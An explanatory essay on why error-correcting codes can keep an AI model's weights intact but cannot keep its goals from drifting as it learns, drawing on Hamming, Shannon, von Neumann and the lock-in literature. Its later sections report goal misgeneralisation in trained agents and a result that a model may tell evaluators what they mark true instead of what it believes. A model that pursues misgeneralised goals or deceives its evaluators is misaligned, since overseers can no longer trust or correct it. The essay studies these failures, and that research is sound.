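# Why error-correcting codes secure copying but not goal preservation in learning systems

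## The claim and where it comes from

A digital file can last for as long as someone keeps replacing the hardware that holds it. Disks wear out and stray particles flip bits, but a file can stay identical through thousands of copies. Engineers protect it with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a machine can find and restore a limited number of damaged ones. A trained AI model is also a file, and some people who write about the long-run future have concluded from this that an AI could keep the same goals for millions of years, which no human institution has come close to doing.

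A system's goals, or values (the two words mean the same here), are the outcomes it systematically chooses actions to bring about across many situations. Whether an error-correcting code can protect those goals depends on what the file holds and how people change it.

### The file and what changes it

A model such as the one behind a chatbot has two parts, code and weights. The code lays out a neural network, which is in effect a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. The weights are the numbers used in those multiplications, and a large model has many billions of them. *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations policy paper on openly released models, describes them as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour. Two models can run on the same code and behave quite differently because their weights differ. Anyone with both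 parts can run the model. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, counts a model as open once the public can get its weights, for instance by downloading them.

To train a network, a program starts with more or less random weights, runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the first and largest round of training, called pretraining, uses text scraped from the internet. According to *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), developers usually then refine the model before release with supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

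Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data or a new task. It uses the same procedure as the original training but starts from the trained weights, and it usually produces a file with the same layout but different numbers. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights that run alongside them, so the model's behaviour depends on both sets.

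Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data sets without starting again. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) gives a bare version of it, in which a model learns twenty facts one at a time. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and Δᵢ for the change that the i-th fact brings, then

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + Δᵢ

and the final weights are the original ones plus the sum of twenty changes. The changes are not independent of one another, since the training program works out each of them on weights that the earlier ones have already altered.

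Distillation leaves the first model's file unchanged and produces a second. Developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is often much smaller and may have a different architecture, so its weights need not correspond to the teacher's. According to *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning preserves the internal representations of the model it starts from, whereas distillation carries over the mapping from inputs to outputs, and the internals differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that some researchers have used distillation to fine-tune highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one.

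Most language models do no learning of this kind while people use them. *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes that most developers of AI agents deploy them with frozen weights because repeated updates are costly and complex. When a deployed model does keep learning, the provider usually updates it centrally every few weeks or months, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes. Developers also have a reason to leave the weights unchanged that is unrelated to computing costs. A released model has test results, a red-team review (a trial by people who try to make it misbehave) and sometimes an outside sign-off, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that these all apply to one specific set of weights. Once the operator trains the model on something new, the old approvals no longer apply. In practice, then, people already treat an exact copy and an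 updated model as different things, even when both have the same name.

### From self-copying machines to lasting goals

The idea that codes could preserve goals grew out of an older argument about evolution. Many people have assumed that natural selection will go on shaping whatever copies itself, machines included. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, disputed this in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He started from Price's equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form reads

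change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Selection can only work on differences. If every copy is the same, a characteristic has no variance, so its covariance with reproductive success is zero and its average doesn't change. Living things always have some variance because DNA picks up roughly one error per hundred million bases in each generation. Yudkowsky took up a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, that designers encrypt the building instructions of any self-copying device so that a single flipped bit scrambles the whole text. Damaged instructions would then be useless instead of slightly different, and the devices would hardly evolve.

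Yudkowsky also noticed that a machine can inherit a change that no check on its instructions would catch. Suppose a robot arm fails to place one carbon atom, and the missing atom causes the next arm it builds to fail in the same way. The fault passes from parent to offspring while the encrypted instructions stay intact. He doubted that such faults would affect reproduction enough to matter, which was a fair reply for his purpose.

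Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run consequences of AI, introduced goals into the discussion in 2012. He imagined two civilisations that start to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. It seems that the Locusts must win, since they put all their resources into spreading, and that whatever the Eudaimonians care about will be displaced.

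Shulman answered that the Eudaimonians could also spread at nearly full speed, and start making happy lives only after reaching the most distant galaxies within range. Their self-copying probes would need an AI and astronomical and technical data in any case, perhaps many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to switch to making happy lives at the end might add one part in a billion to this information. Most of a probe's mass would be fuel, shielding and machinery, so Shulman put the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. While the Locusts covered ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, far less than the difference made by the uneven spacing of the stars. The gap also could not widen forever, because the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach.

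The plan's obvious weak point is that the instructions have to survive billions of years of copying without helping the probes that carry them, and genes in that position tend to accumulate mutations. Shulman answered that digital storage allows machines to compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes, which makes a substantive mutation "many orders of magnitude less likely than in Earthly life". This is a convincing answer to mutation, but a mutation here is a copying error, and the argument did not cover what a probe might learn on the way. Shulman did allow for a version in which the instructions merely told the probes to obey later orders from behind the frontier. The stored text would then not have to spell out what a good outcome is, but the probes would still have to be disposed to obey when the orders came.

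The argument came up again in 2021, in a dispute about competition between two AI researchers, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano. In March of that year, Critch published a set of stories in which automated companies, under pressure from rivals to produce more, gradually stop serving human beings. Christiano doubted that competition alone would have this effect. He granted that one might expect anyone who invests less than everything to lose out eventually, but he thought a system would give up very little efficiency to preserve human values, even over cosmological time, and he linked to Shulman's post for the reasoning. Critch accepted that the long-run loss was tiny, but worried that companies that ignore human values might quickly overtake the rest early on. They disagreed about how much a system loses by preserving human values, and neither addressed whether those values would survive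 in a system that keeps learning. The exchange therefore doesn't support that further claim, although a reader who followed the link could easily conclude that the values would survive.

Other writers connected copying and values more directly. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in a 2022 book that AI software is potentially immortal because people can copy it with high fidelity, and that this, together with rapid technological progress, makes a permanent fixing of values a real possibility. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality seems far from enough. Firms, cities, nations and software all lack a fixed lifespan, he wrote, yet their values often change. The software example is loose, since software mostly changes because people rewrite it, but his examples do show that a thing can last without staying the same. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*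 (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill wrote that perfect replication, combined with moving from old hardware to new, could allow minds whose exact values persist unchanged for potentially millions of years. The essay also describes reloading the original system from time to time to check on AIs that learn and update their weights, which would be unnecessary if copying alone preserved their values. People also make the inference much more crudely in conversation. *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* describes a physicist who insisted that "super good error correction code" would solve the whole problem of controlling advanced AI.

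### How its proponents limited the idea

Shulman himself has said that codes do less than this. The occasion was an online exchange with a critic who had read his argument, by way of Christiano's comment, as a proposal for keeping advanced AI safe. The critic thought it contradictory. A probe able to settle new star systems must learn new ways of turning inputs into outputs, and a comparison with the original copies cannot tell which of the resulting changes are errors. (The critic went further and held that no method of error correction, of any kind, could keep such a system safe in the long run.)

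Shulman replied that this overstated the part that codes play in his argument. Codes allow the same programs to remain available "and evaluate things for eons", including later changes to other systems. But codes "don't cover all changes that could derive from learning". He added that there were other reasons why a learning system might keep its good or terrible properties, but did not go into them. On this reading, codes keep the evaluating programs unchanged but do not guarantee that those programs can recognise a bad change.

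The fullest account of the limit is in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Shulman wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel and which first appeared in October 2022. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, possibly trillions. Error correction is important to their argument because it would let an institution store even very detailed values, including whole minds, with almost no risk of corruption.

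However, storing values is only part of the task. In section 6.2, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that digital error correction guarantees that a machine stores data and executes programs correctly, but does not protect against "unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". An AI carrying out a mission in the real world cannot avoid such processing, because it must learn facts and adjust its rules of thumb to new challenges and local conditions.

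Suppose an institution gives an AI the task of protecting democratic government. Over the years the AI learns about new kinds of election, new media and new ways to cheat, and its weights change with every round of learning. The training program runs as intended, and the storage system records every bit correctly. If the AI ends up protecting something its makers would not call democracy, an error-correcting code will find no error, and it will protect the new weights as well as it protected the old ones.

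According to the three authors, whether learning would do this to an AI's goals depends on how the AI holds them. Designers might manage to keep the goals separate from the rest of the system's thinking, for example as an explicit formula that scores outcomes, and learning would then not change the formula. One of the authors later agreed with a reader that in such a case one could preserve the goals by storing that one file with enough redundancy and error correction. Humans, the only general intelligence available for comparison, do not seem to work this way. Their values appear to be spread over many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and if the same is true of AGI, it is hard to be sure that new experience would never change them. Even a separate statement of the goals would have to use concepts that the system has learned, such as "democracy" or "person". The authors single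 this out as an especially difficult case, because it is unclear what happens to the goals if the meaning of those concepts changes.

*To evolve or not to evolve*, a proposal for keeping self-replicating machines in space under control, prescribes error detection and correction coding to stop the machines from evolving. It prescribes a separate measure, fixed neural weights, to stop them from learning on the job. The design is consistent, but fixed weights rule out the learning that, according to *AGI and Lock-in*, an AI needs to pursue a mission competently.

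Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman still think lasting goals are possible. They find it plausible that drift, an unintended change in goals caused by learning, would be exceptionally rare, and they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate it by resetting, testing and supervising its AI systems. They are less sure of this than they are about storing information, and concede that they have no arguments that identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

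The claim is therefore only that, because error-correcting codes can keep an AI's weights intact for as long as someone maintains them, codes can also keep its goals intact while it continues to learn. Even if this claim is false, a system might have stable goals for some other reason, such as how its designers built it or how others oversee it.

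## How an error-correcting code works and what it assumes

With ordinary storage, a machine reading back a string of bits cannot detect whether one has flipped. If 1011 turns into 1010, the result is just another four-bit message. To make errors detectable, an error-correcting code stores more bits than the message needs and uses only a small share of the strings those bits could form. The strings it uses are called codewords. When a flip turns a codeword into a string that isn't one, the machine can detect the error and often recover the original.

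The simplest code stores every bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. A machine that reads 010 takes the majority and returns 0. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three copies flip.

A code can repair more damage when its codewords are farther apart. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ, so 000 and 111 are at distance 3. A decoder, the program or circuit that interprets the stored string, picks the codeword nearest to it. This is the best guess as long as each bit is more likely to survive than to flip, because a given single flip is then more likely than a given pair of flips. If every pair of codewords is at least d apart, the decoder can repair up to (d − 1)/2 flips, rounded down, since the damaged string is still nearer to the original than to any other codeword. A code with a minimum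 distance of 3 can therefore repair one flip, and a code with a minimum distance of 5 can repair two.

### The Hamming (7,4) code

Tripling each bit turns a four-bit message into twelve bits. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories who was frustrated by an error-prone punched-card reader, found a code that uses only seven bits and can still correct any single flip. Claude Shannon gave this code as an example in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory, and credited Hamming with the method.

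The four message bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold parity bits, which the encoder sets so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

| Check | Positions it covers |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The bits of the message 1011 go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, in that order. Group A then has two ones, so position 1 gets a 0. Group B has three, so position 2 gets a 1 to make four. Group C has two, so position 4 gets a 0. The codeword is 0110011.

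Now suppose a stray particle flips bit 5, and the string becomes 0110111. The decoder counts the ones in each group again and finds three in group A, four in group B and three in group C. It writes 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one, in the order C, B, A, and gets 101, which is 5 in binary. It then flips bit 5 back and recovers 0110011. This works for every position because Hamming assigned positions to groups by their binary numbers. Position 5 is 101, so it belongs to C and A but not to B, while position 4 is 100 and belongs only to C.

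The code has sixteen codewords, one for each four-bit message, and any two of them differ in at least three bits. Each codeword has seven neighbours that differ from it by one flip. Sixteen groups of eight make 128, which is the number of seven-bit strings, so every string is either a codeword or one flip from exactly one codeword. The decoder therefore always returns a codeword, even if it is the wrong one. If bits 4 and 5 of the codeword 0110011 both flip, the stored string is 0111111 and the checks give 001. The decoder then flips bit 1 and returns 1111111, the codeword for 1111. If bit 1 had flipped as well, the stored string would have been 1111111, and all three checks would have passed.

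### A deliberate edit

Suppose the hardware works perfectly, but someone changes the message from 1011 to 1010 and saves it. The encoder computes new parity bits and stores 1011010. All the checks pass, as they should. If a particle later flips bit 2, the checks give 010, and the decoder restores 1011010. The code now protects the edited message as well as it did the original, and the seven stored bits contain no trace of the old message. A hash, a short value computed from a file, would reveal the edit, but only to someone who had kept the hash of the original.

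Whether the decoder preserves an edit depends on how the edit reaches the storage. If someone instead flips only the last bit of the old codeword directly in memory, the result is 0110010. All three checks then fail, giving 111, which is binary for 7, so the decoder flips bit 7 back and returns 1011. The decoder treats the edit as damage because it bypassed the encoder, although it would have preserved the same change to the message if the encoder had made it. A training program that saves a new set of weights goes through the encoder, so the decoder preserves them.

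### The noisy-channel theorem

Hamming's code fails when two bits in a block flip, and a long file has many blocks in which this can happen. More redundancy makes failures rarer, and the simplest way to add it is to repeat each bit. Suppose a channel, meaning any medium that carries or stores bits, flips one bit in a hundred. With three copies of each bit, a majority vote gets about 3 bits in 10,000 wrong, and with five copies about 1 in 100,000. Pushing the error rate towards zero this way requires adding copies without limit, until almost none of the storage holds new information.

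Shannon proved that this is unnecessary. Every channel has a capacity C, which for present purposes is the largest number of message bits that each stored bit can carry reliably. If the channel flips each bit independently with probability p, then

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a channel flips one bit in a hundred, its capacity C is about 0.919. This is lower than 0.99, the fraction of bits that arrive correctly, because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong. If the channel flipped half of all bits, half would still arrive correctly by chance, but the capacity would be zero. Shannon pointed out that tossing a coin at the receiving end would work just as well.

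By the noisy-channel theorem, codes can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below C, but not at any rate above it. If one bit in a hundred flips, slightly more than 9 percent extra storage is therefore enough in principle, whether the user can tolerate one error in a million or one in a trillion. Stricter requirements call for longer blocks but not for a larger share of redundancy.

Shannon proved that good codes exist without constructing one. He averaged the error rate over all codes with randomly chosen codewords and showed that this average falls towards zero as the blocks get longer, so at least one code must do as well as the average. He admitted that, apart from some trivial and limiting cases, nobody had an explicit way to build such codes, and he suspected that this was no accident. Engineers have since largely solved the problem, and according to Forethought the best codes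 now come close to the theoretical limit.

Under the theorem, errors can be made arbitrarily rare, but their probability never reaches zero. The redundancy also has to suit the kind of noise. Shannon's system has to work for every message in a given set, because its designer cannot know in advance which one the sender will choose. Shannon therefore set meaning aside at the start, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". This explains the result of the deliberate edit, because a code that handled 1011 well and 1010 badly would be defective.

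### A petabyte for a billion years

Storing a file is like sending a message to a later date, except that the noise never stops. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out what happens to a single bit of memory that goes wrong with probability ε at every step. If it starts out right, the chance that it is right after s steps is

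½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ

which shrinks towards one half. The memory ends up containing nothing, since a bit that is equally likely to be right or wrong tells the reader nothing about the original. Redundancy alone only postpones this. Something has to repair the copies while most of them are still good, or, as Peter Gács (1986) wrote of information held during a computation, it "must be actively maintained".

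In reply to a reader's question, Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, estimated how much extra storage a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data would need to last a billion years. He started from a published failure rate for working memory, which comes to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. He assumed a simple code in which the machine keeps several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day.

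With a single copy there is nothing to vote on. A billion years is 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so the chance that a given bit never flips is

e^(−1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 3.65 × 10¹¹) ≈ e^(−5.5) ≈ 0.4%

With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if two of them flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)². With five copies it takes three flips in a day, and the chance is about 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³. Multiplying by the number of days, and then by the 8 × 10¹⁵ bits in a petabyte, gives these totals:

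| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit is ever lost | Wrong bits to expect in the petabyte | Chance that the whole petabyte is intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | about half of them | practically zero |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about two million | practically zero |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0001 | about 99.99% |

Going from three copies to five takes the file from two million errors to almost certainly none. This result depends heavily on the daily reset. If the machine voted only once a month, flips would have thirty times as long to accumulate between votes, and the chance of at least one error with five copies would rise from about 0.01 percent to more than 8 percent. But if it voted much more often than once a day, faults in the resetting operation itself might outnumber the flips it repairs.

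These measures don't protect the data if an earthquake destroys the building, so Finnveden proposed keeping the whole arrangement at five sites. He gave each site a 0.1 percent chance of failing each day, or about one failure every three years, which he thought pessimistic, and assumed that someone replaces a lost site within a day. The data is then lost only if all five sites fail on the same day, and the chance that this never happens in a billion years is about 99.96 percent. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

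The reader worried that a civilisation that used 24/25 of its storage for redundancy would lose out to rivals. Finnveden agreed that the burden would be heavy if it applied to all data, but thought it would be small for a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. A better code would also need much less than 25 times the space. The estimate is weak in assuming that sites fail independently. An event with a one in a million chance each year of destroying all five sites at once would be expected about a thousand times in a billion years. As Finnveden said, the scheme also needs a working civilisation to supply power and replace old hardware. His figures are convincing for their purpose, which was to estimate the resources that maintained storage would need.

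### From storage to computation

An AI has to be run as well as stored, and a computation can go wrong even if its inputs are correct. Von Neumann studied this problem in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952. He asked whether one could build a reliable machine from simple logical components that each give the wrong output with probability ε.

His starting idea was to build everything three times and take a majority vote. The component that takes the vote is also unreliable, though. If each of the three machines is wrong with probability η, the voted result is wrong with probability

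η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each component fails with a probability ε below one sixth, repeated voting holds the error rate at a stable level slightly above ε. With components that fail 8 percent of the time, for example, the error rate settles at about 10 percent. If ε is one sixth or more, repeated voting raises the error rate until the output is no better than a coin toss. Even when ε is below one sixth, the final result can't be more reliable than the last component that handled it. The method is also impractical for long calculations, because the number of components roughly triples with each additional step. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many components, a factor that von Neumann put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe.

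He got much further by replacing every wire with a bundle of N wires that all carry the same signal. If at least 93 percent of the wires in a bundle are on, the bundle means yes. If at most 7 percent are on, it means no, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. A logical operation on two bundles can roughly double the share of wrong wires, so a restoring stage after each operation reduces the errors before the next one. It shuffles the wires, groups them in threes and takes the majority in each group. A bundle with 10 percent of its wires wrong comes out with about 3 percent wrong, apart from any new faults in the restoring stage.

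Von Neumann calculated how much redundancy a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each firing once every five microseconds, would need to run for eight hours between errors. If each component failed once in 200 operations, a bundle of about 14,000 wires would have to replace every wire. He called this impractical with the technology of the day. But making the bundles another 25 percent larger would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable, because a bundle fails only when a large number of its wires fail together.

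The same steepness determines how much redundancy a long computation needs. In a computation of w operations, each operation must have a failure probability well below 1/w. Since the failure rate falls exponentially as the bundles get thicker, their thickness only has to grow in proportion to log w, and the total number of operations, including redundant ones, grows in proportion to w log w. A computation of a trillion operations is a million times as long as one of a million, but each operation needs only about twice as much redundancy. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, credit von Neumann with the argument for this logarithmic overhead and two later mathematicians, Dobrushin and Ortyukov, with making it rigorous.

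The shuffling requires wires between arbitrary points, which is awkward in a real machine. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) describes an alternative for cellular automata, grids of simple cells that each respond only to their neighbours. Repeating each symbol about log²(ST) times is enough to simulate a computation that uses S cells for T steps. This is more repetition than a plain logarithm would give, but it still grows slowly with the size of the computation.

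All these results guarantee that the noisy machine computes what a faultless machine of the same design would compute. In the same lectures von Neumann sketched a small network that learns. After signal b has followed signal a 256 times, the network starts to predict b whenever a occurs, and a refined version stops doing so after 64 counterexamples in a row. Thicker bundles would help such a network count correctly, but they would not preserve its first prediction. If b stopped following a, greater reliability would make the refined version more likely to drop the prediction after the 64th counterexample in a row, as designed.

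### What the guarantees assume

1. **The symbols are discrete.** A decoder can restore a bit because the bit has only two proper values, and anything in between must be a fault. The number of values can be larger than two, and Tan and colleagues proved that larger alphabets can tolerate more noise, but it has to be finite. Current AI systems meet this condition, since almost all of them run on digital numbers. Forethought adds that a digital machine could simulate an analogue one as precisely as anyone wanted.

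2. **The message is fixed, or it comes from a known set of valid ones.** Finnveden's daily vote restores whatever most copies held the day before. Hamming's decoder restores the nearest of sixteen codewords, and since every four-bit message has a codeword, it accepts them all. Someone who wanted it to reject 1010 would have to strike that message off the list beforehand, which requires knowing that it is a bad one.

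3. **The errors are largely independent, limited in number and unrelated to what the message means.** Hamming's code repairs a single flip in a block whatever caused it, but the estimates of how seldom two or three flips coincide depend on independence. Forethought's example of a failure is a meteor that hits a computer and affects every bit at once. Von Neumann thought even his own assumption of a constant error rate unrealistic, because a component's failures may depend on its inputs, its age and what it did before. He also warned that in a circuit with feedback the machine may store a mistake and go on repeating it. As for meaning, a stray particle is as likely to hit an important bit as a trivial one, whereas people who edit a file choose their changes for what they will do.

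4. **The decoder is itself reliable.** The Hamming example takes for granted that the machine counts the ones correctly. Finnveden treated errors in the voting as negligible, though he allowed that a design that made them so might need somewhat more than five copies. Engineers can build the decoder from faulty parts too, and *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) takes up this problem for memories, but the parts still have to be good enough. In von Neumann's scheme of repeated three-way votes, a component that fails one time in six is already too unreliable for any number of votes to help.

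## Same bits, same behaviour, same goals

An error-correcting code protects a string of bits, but people who want to preserve an AI's goals care about the bits only because of what the system does with them. A copy can match its original in its bits, in its behaviour or in its goals, and each kind of match needs its own definition.

Syntactic fidelity means the copy has the same bits as the original, so the Hamming distance between the two files is zero. Anyone who has both files can check this by comparing them.

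Behavioural fidelity means that the two models respond in the same way, or nearly so, over a stated range of inputs. A language model's response to an input x is a probability distribution over possible outputs, so the definition needs a measure of how far apart two distributions lie. The usual choice is the KL divergence. If the original gives output y with probability P(y|x) and the copy gives it with probability Q(y|x), then

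KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y|x) log₂ [P(y|x) / Q(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all outputs. It is zero only when the distributions are the same. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) interprets it as the expected number of extra bits it takes to encode samples from P with a compression scheme designed for Q. If the original answers yes to some question 90 percent of the time and the copy 80 percent of the time, the divergence is about 0.05 bits. The copy has behavioural fidelity to within ε over an input distribution D if

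E [KL(P‖Q)] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D

that is, if the average divergence over inputs from D is at most ε.

An average divergence can hide rare but large differences. If two models agree on everything except one input in a million, and diverge by 10 bits there, the average is 0.00001 bits. The measure is also asymmetric. If the original never deletes a user's files and the copy does so one time in a hundred, the divergence is only about 0.015 bits. If the original sometimes deletes files and the copy never does, the divergence is infinite. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) calls two networks strictly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. If each copy in a chain is strictly equivalent to the one before it, the last is strictly equivalent to the first. With approximate equivalence, small differences can accumulate, so the last of a hundred copies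 can be far from the first even if each is close to the one before it.

Goal fidelity means the copy pursues the same goals as the original, both on inputs from D and in situations neither has encountered. There is no agreed formula for it. The new situations matter most, because a system that runs for millions of years will spend nearly all its time outside any D its makers could have sampled.

Warren Weaver drew a similar division in his introduction to *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), the book that reprinted Shannon's paper. The technical problem is how accurately symbols can be transmitted, the semantic problem is how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and the effectiveness problem is how well the received meaning produces the desired conduct. Syntactic fidelity belongs to the technical problem. Behaviour and goals correspond less exactly to the other two, since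 a goal involves both how a system interprets an instruction and what it then does. Weaver acknowledged that his categories overlap.

Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. Weaver pointed out that the engineering may still be relevant to meaning, because the accuracy of transmission limits how accurately a message can convey meaning or influence conduct. Similarly, damage to an AI's weights file may well damage its goals, so it's worth preventing, but an undamaged file may hold any goals.

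### What follows from what

Identical bits give identical behaviour only if the code that runs them, the numerical execution and the inputs are also the same. Machines sometimes round the same calculation differently. Inputs can differ too, so two copies of a program that guards "this building" will work for different outcomes if their owners install them in different buildings. When all these conditions match, the two systems respond alike in every situation, so they also pursue the same goals. The case for codes is therefore sound for systems that never learn. An exact copy of such a system will respond to a given situation in a million years as the original would today.

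The reverse inference, from behaviour to bits, fails even for very small networks. Take one with a single input and two hidden units, the intermediate calculations between input and output:

f(x) = 2·r(x − 1) + 3·r(x + 4)

Here r, known as ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The file lists the weights of the first unit and then those of the second, as 1, −1, 2, 1, 4, 3. Someone who swaps the units, together with their connections, gets the file 1, 4, 3, 1, −1, 2. For x = 5 the first network computes 8 + 27 and the second 27 + 8. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule for a layer of any width:

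Σ a_π(j) σ(w_π(j)·x + b_π(j)) = Σ a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j)

Each unit j has incoming weights w_j, a constant b_j and outgoing weights a_j, σ is the function that every unit applies (r in the example), and π is any reordering of the units. A layer with a thousand hidden units has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ orderings, which all compute the same function, apart from small rounding differences when a machine adds the terms in another order. With ReLU, doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. Each of these changes gives the file a different hash. A matching hash is therefore good evidence that two models are the same, but a mismatch is weak evidence that they behave differently.

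Testing whether two networks compute the same function is harder than comparing their files. According to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), an efficient method exists for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but with two or more the problem is coNP-complete. Once someone finds an input on which two such networks differ, the difference is quick to verify, but no known method is always fast at confirming that no such input exists.

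Shared goals don't guarantee shared behaviour either. Two doctors who both want to cure a patient will prescribe different drugs if they disagree about the diagnosis.

### The coin and the right-hand wall

Two systems that behave the same on D may also pursue different goals elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something other than the goal its makers intended. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored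 it and went to the right-hand end, still dodging enemies competently.

No weight changed between training and test, so neither storage errors nor drift can explain the result. A second agent that had learned to pursue the coin itself could act identically to the first at every step on the training levels, with a KL divergence of zero, and no test on those levels would distinguish them.

The same researchers trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. They trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. A fourth agent was rewarded for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests,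 it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

Later work confirmed the coin result and showed that a success rate can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the randomly placed coin in 59 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent was collecting coins that happened to be on its way. More varied training helps, though the designer has to anticipate the ambiguity first. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2 percent of training levels had randomly placed coins, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere.

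*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) also identified parts of a maze agent's network that track where the cheese is. When the researchers overwrote these with values from a maze that had cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually still went to the top right, where the cheese had been during training. Both the cheese and the corner influenced the network, so it is hard to say which was "the" goal.

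Agents can have goals to preserve even outside D. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents, each to reach one coloured shape in a maze, or first one and then another. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and gave each object a score like a chess rating. The scores predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the pairs not used to fit them. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that their training had never tested. Early goals still influenced these preferences after later training, and when two training goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the outcome significantly. Shape mattered more than colour in these experiments, whereas the agent that chose the yellow gem had followed colour, so there seems to be no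 general rule about which feature a network will pick up.

Language models can show the same ambiguity. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic trained two models on synthetic documents about the principles they were supposed to follow. One set explained certain cheese preferences in terms of affordability, the other in terms of pro-American values. Anthropic then fine-tuned both models identically on the cheese preferences, and each generalised towards the value in its own documents. Training on such documents is not a reliable way to set goals, though. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that its effects carried over only inconsistently to principles that the fine-tuning left out, and that it worked less well still when the documents described the behaviour without demonstrating it.

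Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in general form in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are best for both goals in every training situation. If the best policies for the two goals differ outside training, and the training method does not favour any agent over others that do equally well in training, it may produce an agent with the wrong goal. The second condition is a strong assumption, because real training methods favour some solutions over others, as the maze experiments show. The proof also does not establish how often training would produce the wrong goal.

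Asking the system about its goals doesn't solve this problem, because its answers are also behaviour. Friedl and colleagues prove that even training on perfectly correct feedback may produce a system that gives the answers its evaluators would mark as true instead of the ones it believes. Weaver gave an older example in a footnote. The horses of Elberfeld, famous for their arithmetic, spelled out an emphatic "No" when their owner asked whether they could see small movements, after a critic had shown that they were reacting to such movements of their trainer's head.

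### Codes that protect more than bits

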